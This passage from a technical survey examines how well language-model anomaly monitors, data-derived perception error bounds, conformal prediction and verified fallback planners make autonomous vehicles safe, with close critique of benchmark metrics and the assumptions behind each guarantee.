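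The language model's figures overstate its performance. Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as found if the monitor raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms separately for each observation. At two observations a second, a false alarm rate of 22% means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds.

Most of the mistakes came from OWL-ViT, which in one case described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard. When the researchers gave the language model correct descriptions, it found every anomaly and its false positive rate fell to 8%. But it flagged only 9% of ordinary perception errors, compared with 80% for SCOD at a similar false positive rate, so a car might need both kinds of monitor.

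### The same scenes, frame by frame

In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on these same simulated scenes. It uses DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features from 142 million images, to divide each image into 256 patches and describe each patch with 384 numbers. The detector compares the patches with a database of ordinary driving and flags any without a close match. A second version first outlines each object and averages the numbers for the patches inside it. Each cell below gives the share of anomalous frames found, followed by the false positive rate.

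| Scene | GPT-4o | Patches | Whole objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12%, 3% | 4%, 33% | 17%, 11% |
| Carried traffic light | 30%, 6% | 37%, 38% | 54%, 17% |
| Strange object | 62%, 8% | 57%, 33% | 37%, 18% |
| All scenes | 33%, 3% | 36%, 36% | 44%, 17% |

Much of the gap between GPT-4o's 12% for billboards and the 94% in the 2023 study could come from how the studies counted detections. A monitor with an independent 12% chance of flagging each frame has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 20 frames. Real frames aren't independent, and the two studies also used different models and prompts.

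Ronecker and colleagues conclude that the whole-object method performs about as well as GPT-4o, based on the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. F1 depends on how common anomalies are in the test data. If one frame in 10,000 were anomalous, GPT-4o would raise about 900 false alarms for each anomalous frame it found, and the whole-object method about 3,900.

The patch method mostly reacted to novelty. In some truck scenes it flagged only the Cybertruck, which was missing from its database, and not the traffic light on the back.

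### Unknown objects on the road

Segmentation benchmarks are an easier test because their anomalies are objects outside the classes the network learned. Researchers usually report FPR95, the share of normal pixels a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. They also report average precision, which summarises precision across recall levels.

Anomaly detectors have improved rapidly. On the anomaly track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, a detector based on softmax confidence has an FPR95 of 72.0% and an average precision of 28.0%. He and colleagues reach 3.5% and 95.1% by combining the segmentation network's confidence with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar 2.89% and 92.83%. Its method's average precision was only 75.01% on another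 benchmark, Fishyscapes Lost and Found, although that was the highest of the methods it compared.

The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan shows why AUROC can mislead. In the comparison by He and colleagues, two older methods, ODIN and Mask2Anomaly, have AUROCs of 99.2% and 99.1% but average precisions of 47.8% and 93.3%. Obstacles cover few pixels, so falsely flagging even a small share of the normal pixels can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

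Even an FPR95 of 3.5% leaves about 70,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a two-megapixel image. They may be harmless among the trees, but a patch of them on the road ahead could make the car brake.

### Vision-language models on real photographs

In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) asked more than 30 vision-language models whether each of 100 real driving photographs showed an anomalous scene. Half of the photographs did. GPT-5 found 77% of the anomalies, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 70% and Claude Opus 4.1 found 38%, although 95% of the scenes Claude flagged were anomalous.

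Gemini 2.0 Flash found 62% of anomalies when asked directly, and 90% when it had to describe the street, the signs and signals, the movable objects and the weather before using those descriptions to judge the scene.

Brusnicki and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on several thousand labelled photographs. It found 90.8% of anomalies, had an overall accuracy of 93.8%, and took 0.08 seconds per image. On a balanced test set, those figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.2%. If one scene in 10,000 were anomalous, that rate would produce roughly 350 false alarms for each anomaly found.

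In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose a vision-language model that checks the road once or twice a second and hands control to a fail-safe system when it detects an anomaly. They tested NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B on video clips from a British hazard perception test for learner drivers. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, can make the model faster.

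| Version | Hazards found | Precision | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 51 of 66 | 37.8% | 59.8% | 0.49 s |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 7 of 66 | 28.0% | 68.7% | 0.44 s |

The 4-bit version has the higher accuracy despite missing 59 hazards, because 180 of the 246 test results were for normal driving. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 73% accurate.

Runwal and colleagues set targets of 90% recall and 80% precision. They acknowledge missing the recall target but say that the system meets the precision target, at 82.8%. That figure comes from a different test, on still images of road surfaces. The claim is weak because 79% of those images showed damage, so flagging every image would have given a precision of 79%.

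### Judging the action as well as the scene

An unusual scene doesn't always require an unusual response. A car that drives past the billboard has behaved correctly, and an alarm would only get in the way. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore ask whether the car's action suits the scene. Their monitor has two stages:

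1. A vision-language model watches part of a clip that ends before the decisive action, and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait.
2. The monitor compares this prediction with what the car did, and raises an alarm if they don't match.

An AI video generator produced the 235 test clips, which covered 15 families of scenes. In one, a stop sign appears on a billboard above a highway. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, reasoned that nobody would put a real stop sign there and predicted "continue". The car stopped instead, so the monitor correctly raised an alarm.

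The monitor found 77.3% of wrong actions, compared with 53.6% for the same model when it simply processed the whole clip and output a verdict. Its false positive rate was also higher, at 12.0% versus 7.2%. In a variant with hand-picked decision times, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases of the usually more dangerous mistake, in which the car ignored a real hazard such as a fire hose lying across the road.

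The monitor was also slow, with a median time of 46.9 seconds per clip. A car at 25 m/s travels almost 1.2 km in that time. Adejumo and colleagues present it as an offline test and do not claim it can run in a car. Some designs limit the use of slow reasoning by running a fast check first. AESOP, for example, calls a language model only after a quick comparison of embeddings raises an alarm.

### When people choose the anomalies

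Because people choose or stage the anomalies in a benchmark, their knowledge of the answers can leak into the detector. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on 12 real scenes that had confused automated cars. As in the 2023 study, OWL-ViT first described each image using a list of phrases. The list included "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights" and similar descriptions of the test scenes, which nobody could write in advance for scenes a car meets on the road.

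Even with this help, the models disagreed. For a truck with stop signs printed on its rear, their confidence that the scene was anomalous was 95%, 90%, 45% and 14%. The test contained no normal scenes, so it can't measure the false positive rate.

Adejumo and colleagues told their model to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of hazards. They chose the wording from more than 30 versions, using the same clips they report results on. The instruction raised the single-stage monitor's accuracy from 62.1% to 74.5%. It helps with billboards, but engineers could write it only because they already knew that billboards were a problem.

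A version trained on some clips scored 93.6% on other clips from the same scenarios, but only about 73% on groups of scenes absent from its training data.

### When the detector learns the camera

A detector can also separate normal from anomalous images for the wrong reason. Runwal and colleagues trained one on clean roads from Cityscapes and damaged roads from RDD2022, and its AUROC was almost exactly 1. They recognised that the two datasets came from different places and cameras, so the detector had probably learned those differences instead of what damage looks like. It also flagged ordinary lane markings.

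SENSE-VAD tries to avoid this problem by pairing many of its simulated anomalies with a matching normal scene. For example, one clip shows a child running away from a parent, and the matching clip shows the child walking calmly beside the parent. Of the 11 video anomaly detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the best had an AUROC of 57.2%.

Two of the detectors scored about 37%, well below 50%. Reversing their scores would give about 63%, better than any of the 11 detectors achieved. The normal and anomalous clips therefore seem to differ in some systematic way that these two detectors pick up but score in the wrong direction. The difference could be the absence of unusual motion, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, or something in the footage itself, since some of the normal clips came from a separate dataset.

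### Shared blind spots

A monitor is most useful when it succeeds in the scenes where perception fails. Suppose perception misreads one in 100 unusual scenes and the monitor misses one in 10. If their failures are independent, both fail in one unusual scene in 1,000. If the monitor instead misses half of the scenes that perception misreads, both fail in one in 200, five times as often. A benchmark that tests only the monitor can't distinguish these cases.

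The monitor and the perception system are likely to fail on some of the same scenes, because they often use the same camera and may have learned from similar images. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key feature of traditional safety monitors because it helps make them reliable, but a vision-language model with billions of parameters lacks this advantage.

Overlap can enter the test data too. Brusnicki and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to draft the labels for their larger dataset, and two people then reviewed and corrected about 5,000 of them. If Gemini and the reviewers both missed a subtle anomaly, the scene is labeled normal. A model trained on these labels learns to miss the anomaly and is scored as correct when it does.

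A monitor's instructions can also cause it to miss things. When Shin told four language models to report only a lung nodule, they left out the other dangerous finding every time. A separate model, given an open-ended question, recovered every omitted finding in a test of 24 cases. A broad question might also help a driving monitor, but Qwen3-VL-4B raised an alarm for every frame when asked a broad question about danger.

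A check that uses different information, such as a map of known signs, may help more than a second judgment of the same image. The map doesn't depend on how realistic a billboard looks.

### Does broad training help with unseen scenes?

The learnability theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but a model trained on much of the internet might still handle most of the strange scenes that occur on real roads. The 2023 study provides some evidence for this. Its language model had no special training for driving, yet it found all 50 appearances of an anomaly when given correct descriptions.

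Adejumo and colleagues made a more direct comparison, in which their model scored 82.1% without any extra training, while trained versions scored about 73% on unseen groups of scenes. General models also did better than specialised ones at predicting the right action, so broad training seems to have helped. Qwen3.8-27B was exactly right for 31 of 72 clips, still less than half, compared with 18 for a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 tuned for driving.

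It is hard to know which scenes are new to these models. The Tesla incidents with the billboard and the truck have been discussed online for years, and recent models' training data probably includes some of that discussion. A good result on those two scenes may partly reflect memorization.

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had newer models drive a real Toyota Corolla through a 127-metre course of cones, a task the models had probably not been trained for. The models received camera images and set the steering and speed directly. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, in under five minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 failed at the first corner.

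The course didn't test anomaly detection, but finishing it is impressive for a general-purpose model. The failures are also relevant to monitoring. Some models placed the lane on the wrong side of a line of cones, and some acted on outdated images because the car had kept moving while they processed the images.

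## Perception error bounds learned from data

Engineers can use anomaly monitors to try to catch the scenes that perception will misread. They can also assume that perception will always be slightly wrong, use data to bound the error, and prove that the vehicle stays safe for every error within that bound. This doesn't require a proof about the perception network itself. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares the method to driving with a bad speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit.

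The safe following distance worked the same way, using invented error limits of 0.5 m/s and 1 m. Finding limits that hold for a real network is harder.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated bound on a perception module's error in given conditions, which engineers use as an assumption in a safety proof. Formally, it is a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. Let h(x, e) be the module's actual output in state x and environment e, where e includes things like lighting and weather. The contract has to meet two conditions:

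- **Conformance.** h(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x in the safe set and every environment e in a stated range.
- **Correctness.** If the vehicle is in the safe set and the controller receives any output in M(x), the next state is also in the safe set.

If both hold, the vehicle never leaves the safe set, by the same induction as before.

Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the equations of motion. Conformance also involves the camera, the weather and the network, so they check it on samples. Mitra and colleagues point out that tools for verifying neural networks can't prove conformance, because these tools relate a network's output to its input image, while a contract relates the output to the true state of the world when the camera took the image.

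### A contract for lane keeping

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built contracts for a simulated electric vehicle on a straight road with a 4 m lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software converts them into two numbers, the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. The researchers built the contract in five steps:

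1. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into a grid. In one version, each cell covered 0.3 m and 3 degrees.
2. For each cell, they collected at least 300 images and fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's output from the true values. The formula captures any consistent bias, such as placing the car too far left.
3. An optimiser looked for the output closest to this prediction that would make the car's tracking error (a combination of offset and heading) grow at the next step. The distance to that output, minus a small numerical allowance, became the radius of the permitted set.
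4. CBMC, a tool that verifies C code, checked the controller and vehicle model with the contract in place of the camera and network.
5. The researchers measured the contract's precision, which is the share of the network's outputs on test images that fell inside the permitted set.

The radius therefore depends on how much error the car can tolerate. Only the last step tests whether the network is accurate enough, and it gives the result as a percentage. On the finest grid, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Precision also rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads instead of two-, four- and six-lane roads.

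Precision was very low near the lane centre. The reason is easier to see with a simpler controller that moves the car towards the centre by a tenth of the estimated offset at each step. If the car is 0.9 m left of the centre, an error of up to 0.9 m in either direction will not steer it away from the centre. If it is 5 cm left, an error of 6 cm can put the estimate on the wrong side of the centre, and the controller then steers the car further away. The tolerable error shrinks to zero at the centre, which is more accuracy than any real network can achieve.

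Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem because a centred car is in little danger. This is true over a single step, but the induction must hold in every state the car visits, and a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time near the centre. A complete proof would need a different safe set, one that lets the car wander a little.

They also warn against treating precision as the probability that the system is safe, because their test images were spread evenly over positions and conditions, unlike the scenes in real driving. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, a later version of the work, Hsieh, Li and colleagues acknowledge that formally linking the contract to the actual network is still well beyond available techniques.

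### A contract for landing

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, worked in the opposite order, first fitting the error bound to data and then checking whether the vehicle could tolerate it. Their simulated aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation.

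To decide how many samples they needed, they used Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ:

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here p is the true share of outputs that obey the contract, and p̂ is the share in n samples. They wanted p to be at least 90%, with a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.1%, which takes about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000. (Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before anyone draws the samples, and their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. A fresh test set would solve this.)

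The first contract was too loose to prove a safe landing, so the algorithm narrowed the lighting conditions over 12 rounds, using the ODD-restriction procedure described earlier. The aircraft's reachable set then stayed inside the required approach corridor, and 92.4% of the sampled outputs satisfied the contract. Some of the excluded conditions were not obvious. Sun at certain angles caused glare that hid the runway's key points when ambient light was nearly normal, but sun from the same angles helped in dimmer light.

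In simulation, all 30 landings in the remaining conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions left it.

However, the proof doesn't fully explain the successful landings, because the theorem requires every observation to satisfy the contract. Of the roughly 30,000 observations from the 30 landings, 29,590 (98.6%) did, which leaves an average of about 14 violations per landing. The aircraft probably still landed successfully because a brief error has little effect on its path. These test results are encouraging, but 30 successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

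Sayan Mitra's team at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts. In Quanta Magazine, Mitra describes the team's result for lane tracking and landing systems as a proof that the system is safe if errors stay within the bounds, plus a statistical guarantee about how often they do. The article overstates this result when it reports that the team "managed to prove the safety" of these systems.

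*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, varying brightness and snow. Misleading pictures are harder to exclude from the operating domain than bad light or snow. A contract for a road with billboards could instead permit the output "stop sign 40 m ahead" when there is no real sign, but the proof would then have to show that stopping there is safe.

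### Using the bound while driving

Because the true state x is unknown during a drive, a controller needs the reverse of M(x), a set of true states that could have produced the current output. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small network to supply such sets for a real quadcopter landing on a pad. If the set was small enough to guarantee a landing within about 5 cm of the target, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that relied on its first measurement failed in 9.

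The same study also tested the bound under changed conditions. Most of the perception error came from a lag between the camera and the quadcopter's position sensor. With the lag used in training, the true position fell outside the predicted set 0.19% of the time. When the researchers increased the camera's image buffer from one frame to five, the rate rose to 11.05%, so changing a software setting broke the bound even though the scene stayed the same.

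Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied the idea in the CARLA simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. At each step, a Bayesian neural network (one with random weights, so that it gives a range of answers) produced a set of states that could explain the perception module's output. The software picked the riskiest state, such as the one with the smallest gap, and the controller acted as if the car were in that state.

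The theorem guarantees that the car stays safe under two main conditions. The true state must always be in the set, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition makes sense for braking but is harder to satisfy for steering, because steering right helps a car at the left edge of its lane and endangers one near the right edge.

Miao and colleagues combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception module, it crashed or left its lane in 45, which were all the scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the drives by an average of only 2.8%. They traced the other 12 failures to cases where the true state was outside the predicted set. On test data from new scenarios, the set contained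 the true state 91.2% of the time.

The correction's success also depended on the controller. It made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with a simple geometric steering controller, but only 6 with a controller based on the Pure Pursuit method.

Wrong labels and missed objects need a different kind of bound. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector gives each label to each true class, sometimes with separate rates for different distances. A model checker (a program that explores every possible sequence of events) uses this table to calculate the probability of a crash. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians, and the car hits one only if the detector misses them in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the car hits a pedestrian in about three of every billion encounters. But errors in successive images are rarely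 independent, so the real figure could be close to 2%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to build an error bound that holds with a chosen probability if new data resemble the held-out data. In split conformal prediction, engineers train the network on one part of their labelled data and measure its errors on another part, the calibration set.

Suppose they have 99 calibration errors and accept a miss rate α of 5%. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one at position k:

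k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

N is the number of calibration errors, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 m, the bound is 0.4 m.

To see why this works, add the next error on the road to the other 99. If it comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It stays within the bound if it takes one of the first 95 places, so:

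P(new error ≤ 95th smallest calibration error) ≥ 95%

The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution, so it still holds for an inaccurate network, but the bound is large.

### From one estimate to a whole drive

A vehicle has to stay safe over many estimates. Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that all 100 estimates in a ten-second manoeuvre stay within their bounds. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at each step (the union bound), so a miss rate of 5% / 100 = 0.05% per step is low enough.

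The calibration set must then be much larger. Position k = ⌈(N + 1) × 0.9995⌉ cannot exceed N, so N must be at least 1,999. With exactly 1,999 recorded manoeuvres, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. For an hour of driving at ten estimates per second, the minimum is 719,999 recordings.

Engineers can avoid this by recording only the largest error in each drive. With 99 drives, the 95th smallest of these values bounds the error at every moment of a new drive with 95% confidence. However, one difficult bend can set the bound for the whole route.

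In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by giving each region of the state space its own error bound. For every recorded run, they take the largest error within each region. They divide the 5% miss rate among the regions, and a search algorithm chooses the regions' boundaries. The program Verisig then computes every state the vehicle could reach if errors stay within the bounds. The method is "statistical-symbolic" because it derives the error bounds from data and the reachable states by exact calculation.

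With probability at least 95%, the vehicle therefore stays inside the computed sets for the whole run. This guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are right and that the new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to turn a corner. They collected 4,000 runs for each and kept half for testing. The table compares their tightest results with those of an earlier method that sets a separate bound for each time step.

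| System | Bounds vary by | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Region | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time step | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48.4 hours |
| Racing car | Region | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 212.5 hours |
| Racing car | Time step | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 195.5 hours |

Smaller reachable sets leave the vehicle more room to manoeuvre. The new method shrank them by about 21% for Mountain Car, but took five times as long. For the racing car it shrank them by only 0.5%, although the verified distance from the wall increased slightly, from 19.8 to almost 21 cm. Verifying five seconds of the racing car's driving took nearly nine days.

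A 5% miss rate is also far too high for public roads. A perception error outside the bounds doesn't always cause a crash, but the proof no longer applies when one occurs. Reducing the miss rate to one drive in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration drives, which brings back the problem of proving safety by mileage.

### An average over similar situations

The conformal argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. A new city, a dirty lens or a different camera buffer can violate it.

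A new controller can also make the recorded perception errors unrepresentative. Geng and colleagues recorded their runs with the same controller that they later verified. If engineers change the steering after seeing the results, the car will visit different positions, where its perception errors may differ.

Geng and colleagues trained the network in their Mountain Car experiment on clear camera images, then blurred the images for both calibration and testing. They describe this as a test under distribution shift, but the shift affected only the network. The conformal bound was calibrated on blurred images, so the experiment doesn't show that the bound would hold for a kind of blur missing from the calibration data.

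Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee applies only to the average over all scenes. If 1% of scenes are strange and the network's error exceeds the bound in every one of them, a bound that holds in 96% of ordinary scenes still holds in 0.99 × 96% ≈ 95% of scenes overall, which meets a 95% guarantee. A passenger approaching a billboard with a stop sign on it can't tell from that overall rate whether the bound holds for that billboard.

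Engineers can also apply conformal prediction to labels, which gives a set such as {real sign, picture of a sign} instead of a distance. The same averaging problem applies. They could calibrate on billboards alone, using at least 19 examples for a 95% guarantee or 999 for 99.9%. But that guarantee would cover only billboards like the ones they collected, so they would have to anticipate the need for such examples. A set that contains both labels may be correct, but the planner cannot use it to decide whether to stop.

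### Correcting for a shift

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a covariate shift, as long as the errors within each kind of scene stay the same. Each calibration error gets a weight:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x)

The weight of scene x is how much more common it is on the new roads than in the calibration set. The bound is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 95% of a total that includes the new scene's weight.

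Suppose a calibration set has 180 clear scenes and 20 foggy ones, and half the scenes in a new city are foggy. Each clear scene gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each foggy scene gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Suppose also that every foggy error is larger than every clear one. The ordinary method would set the bound at the 191st smallest error, which is the 11th smallest foggy error. The weights raise the bound to the 19th smallest foggy error.

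Engineers must know these weights beforehand or estimate them. That is feasible for fog, because they can look up how often it occurs, but much harder for whole camera images, because they would have to estimate how common each image is. If a kind of scene never appears in the calibration set, the set contains no errors from that kind of scene to weight more heavily.

Another method requires only a limit on the size of the shift. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event (the total variation distance). A bound with 95% coverage on the old distribution has at least 95% − δ on the new one. If engineers know that δ is at most 2%, they can keep at least 95% coverage on the new distribution by aiming for 97% on the old one, which means using the 97th smallest of 99 errors.

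Engineers need to know how much will change, even if they don't know what will change. A few unlabelled drives in a new city won't establish a reliable limit for all possible images. If the guarantee applies to whole drives, the limit must too. If each of 100 steps in a drive has an independent 0.1% chance of containing something new, about 9.5% of drives will contain something new, and a 95% guarantee could fall to 85.5%.

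Even a very small δ doesn't protect the strange scenes themselves, because the guarantee is still an average.

### Conformal anomaly detectors

Engineers can use the same ranking argument to set the threshold of an anomaly detector. They calculate anomaly scores for N normal scenes and compare each new score with them:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (N + 1)

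The detector raises an alarm if p is at most 1%. With 999 calibration scenes, this happens when no more than nine scored at least as high as the new scene. If the new scene is normal and exchangeable with the calibration scenes, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%.

Video frames complicate this because each frame depends on the one before. Calibrating on 999 successive frames from one drive is closer to using one example than 999. Engineers can instead treat a short clip as one example and take one clip from each of 999 drives.

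Multiplying the p-values from several checks of the same clip can overstate the evidence. If five checks each give p = 10%, the product is one in 100,000. But if all five respond to the same shadow, they provide only one piece of evidence. A safe rule is to divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of checks and raise an alarm if any p-value is at or below the result. For five checks and a permitted rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.2%. The union bound guarantees that the overall false alarm rate stays within the permitted rate however closely the checks are related, but the rule can make the detector less sensitive.

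These detectors can be built without knowing the anomalies in advance, but their false alarm rate holds only while normal driving stays the same. After a move to a snowier city, ordinary streets may set off alarms far more than 1% of the time.

They also don't limit how often the detector misses anomalies. The calibration set contains only normal scenes, so engineers can't use it to predict how an unfamiliar scene will score. If 400 of the 999 calibration scores are higher than the billboard's, p is about 40% and the detector doesn't flag the billboard. Engineers can lower the threshold score, but they can't calculate how many more anomalies this will catch without examples of the anomalies or an assumption about how they differ from normal scenes.

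## Verified fallback manoeuvres triggered by an anomaly monitor

An alarm about an unusual scene is useful only if the car can still respond safely. Several research groups therefore pair an anomaly monitor with a formally verified controller. The monitor, which has not been proved correct, assesses the scene. The controller ensures that the car can still carry out a fallback manoeuvre, whatever the monitor's output.

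The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A Simplex system has a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs as long as the simple one could still take over safely. For the car approaching a wall, the simple controller would brake at 4 m/s², and the switch would give it control before the distance to the wall fell below v²/8.

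In Simplex, engineers can verify the switch to the fallback controller as well as the controller itself, because the switch only compares a distance and a speed with a formula. No such formula exists for recognising that a stop sign is only a picture on a billboard. The newer systems keep the verified controller but use an unverified anomaly monitor to trigger it.

### A fast check and a slow one

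Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system of this kind called AESOP. It judges a scene in two stages:

1. Before the drive, engineers collect descriptions of ordinary scenes, and a language model converts each one into an embedding.
2. During the drive, an object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small language model converts the list into an embedding as well. The software compares it with the stored ones. If even the closest matches are too different, it raises an alarm.
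3. The alarm starts a larger language model, which reasons through the description and answers either "continue" or the number of a fallback, such as "land in the field".

The first check runs about 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. In most of the experiments, Sinha and colleagues set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for ordinary scenes, so about 5% of ordinary scenes trigger an alarm. If the checks were independent, that would mean about one false alarm a second. In practice the alarms would come in clusters, but they would still cover about three minutes of every hour of ordinary driving. To get one false alarm an hour from independent checks, the false alarm rate would have to be one in 72,000 checks.

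False alarms can be more common on new roads. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of the monitor that computes embeddings directly from images, using the simulated billboards and trucks from the 2023 study. It wrongly flagged 5% of normal scenes when the stored examples included the same routes, and 57% when they didn't.

### Keeping the fallbacks open

The second check takes time, and a fallback can become impossible in the meantime. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s is 80 m from the entrance to a lay-by. The car must slow to 10 m/s to turn in, and braking at 4 m/s² takes (25² − 10²) / (2 × 4) = 65.6 m. If the language model's check takes 1.5 seconds and the car holds its speed, only 42.5 m will be left and the car will miss the entrance.

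AESOP's planner prevents this by computing several trajectories at once. One continues the trip. Each of the others ends in a recovery region, a control-invariant set where the vehicle can safely remain, such as a landing site. Two constraints link them:

- All the trajectories begin with the same command, so the vehicle's next move never rules out the planned recoveries.
- The recovery trajectories stay identical for K time steps, where K is the longest the language model may take to answer. They separate only after that.

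After an alarm, the vehicle keeps all the planned recoveries possible until the answer arrives, usually by slowing down. The car in the example would start braking at once and could still turn into the lay-by 1.5 seconds later.

Sinha and colleagues prove a theorem about this planner. If it can find a feasible set of trajectories at the start, then:

- the vehicle always stays within its limits on position, speed and control
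- at least one recovery trajectory is available at every moment
- if the language model chooses a recovery region, the vehicle reaches it within T + 1 time steps of the alarm and stays there, where T is the length of the planned trajectories

The proof is by induction, much like the one for Pek's fail-safe trajectories. At each step, the planner can reuse the rest of its previous recovery plan and add one action that keeps the vehicle in the recovery region. During the wait, the shared part of the trajectories gets one step shorter at each step, so it lasts until the answer is due.

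The theorem assumes that the vehicle moves exactly as its equations predict and that the language model's answer arrives within K steps. It doesn't establish that the monitor will detect an anomaly or that the language model will choose the right response. The theorem guarantees that the drone will reach the landing site the language model chooses, even if that site is on fire. It also guarantees only that at least one recovery will be available, so the language model may have just one option.

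The list of possible responses also matters. The car should drive past the stop sign on a billboard, but AESOP's "continue" option returns control to the normal driving software, which still has a stop sign on its list of objects and may brake for it. Engineers would have to add an option to ignore the sign.

### Tests with drones

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment, and counted how often the drone reached the recovery region chosen by the language model. A planner that looked for a route only after the model's answer arrived succeeded in 15% of flights. An older planner that kept recovery routes ready but ignored the delay in getting that answer succeeded in 23%, while AESOP succeeded in all of them.

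The 100% follows from the theorem when its assumptions hold. The 23% is more informative because it shows that having a fallback ready when the alarm was raised was rarely enough.

The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed GPT-4 reasoning step by step, it took 18.9 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 25 m/s to travel more than 470 m. For flights with a real drone, they used the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo and set K at 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of 500 trial queries. No answer was late in those flights, but the theorem requires K to cover every query. A designer could make the vehicle recover automatically when an answer is late, which Sinha and colleagues leave for future work.

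A separate test measured the language model's judgement on written descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet. GPT-4 flagged 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones as needing a fallback. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably do better. Any remaining errors would still directly affect the vehicle's behaviour, because the planner reliably carries out the model's decision whether or not it is correct.

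### Finding somewhere to go

AESOP can recover only to places that engineers have marked in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which removes this restriction and does its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong.

While the trip is going normally, a vision-language model takes about 6 seconds to look for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs". Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list the kinds of danger to expect, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, the software compares descriptions of nearby places with the listed dangers in about 0.01 seconds. The planner then takes 1.3 seconds on average to find a route that avoids the dangerous places.

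The comparison can detect some dangerous combinations of objects. In a test with a walking robot on a building site, FORTRESS accepted a person alone and a ladder alone, but matched a person standing on a ladder to "worker injury".

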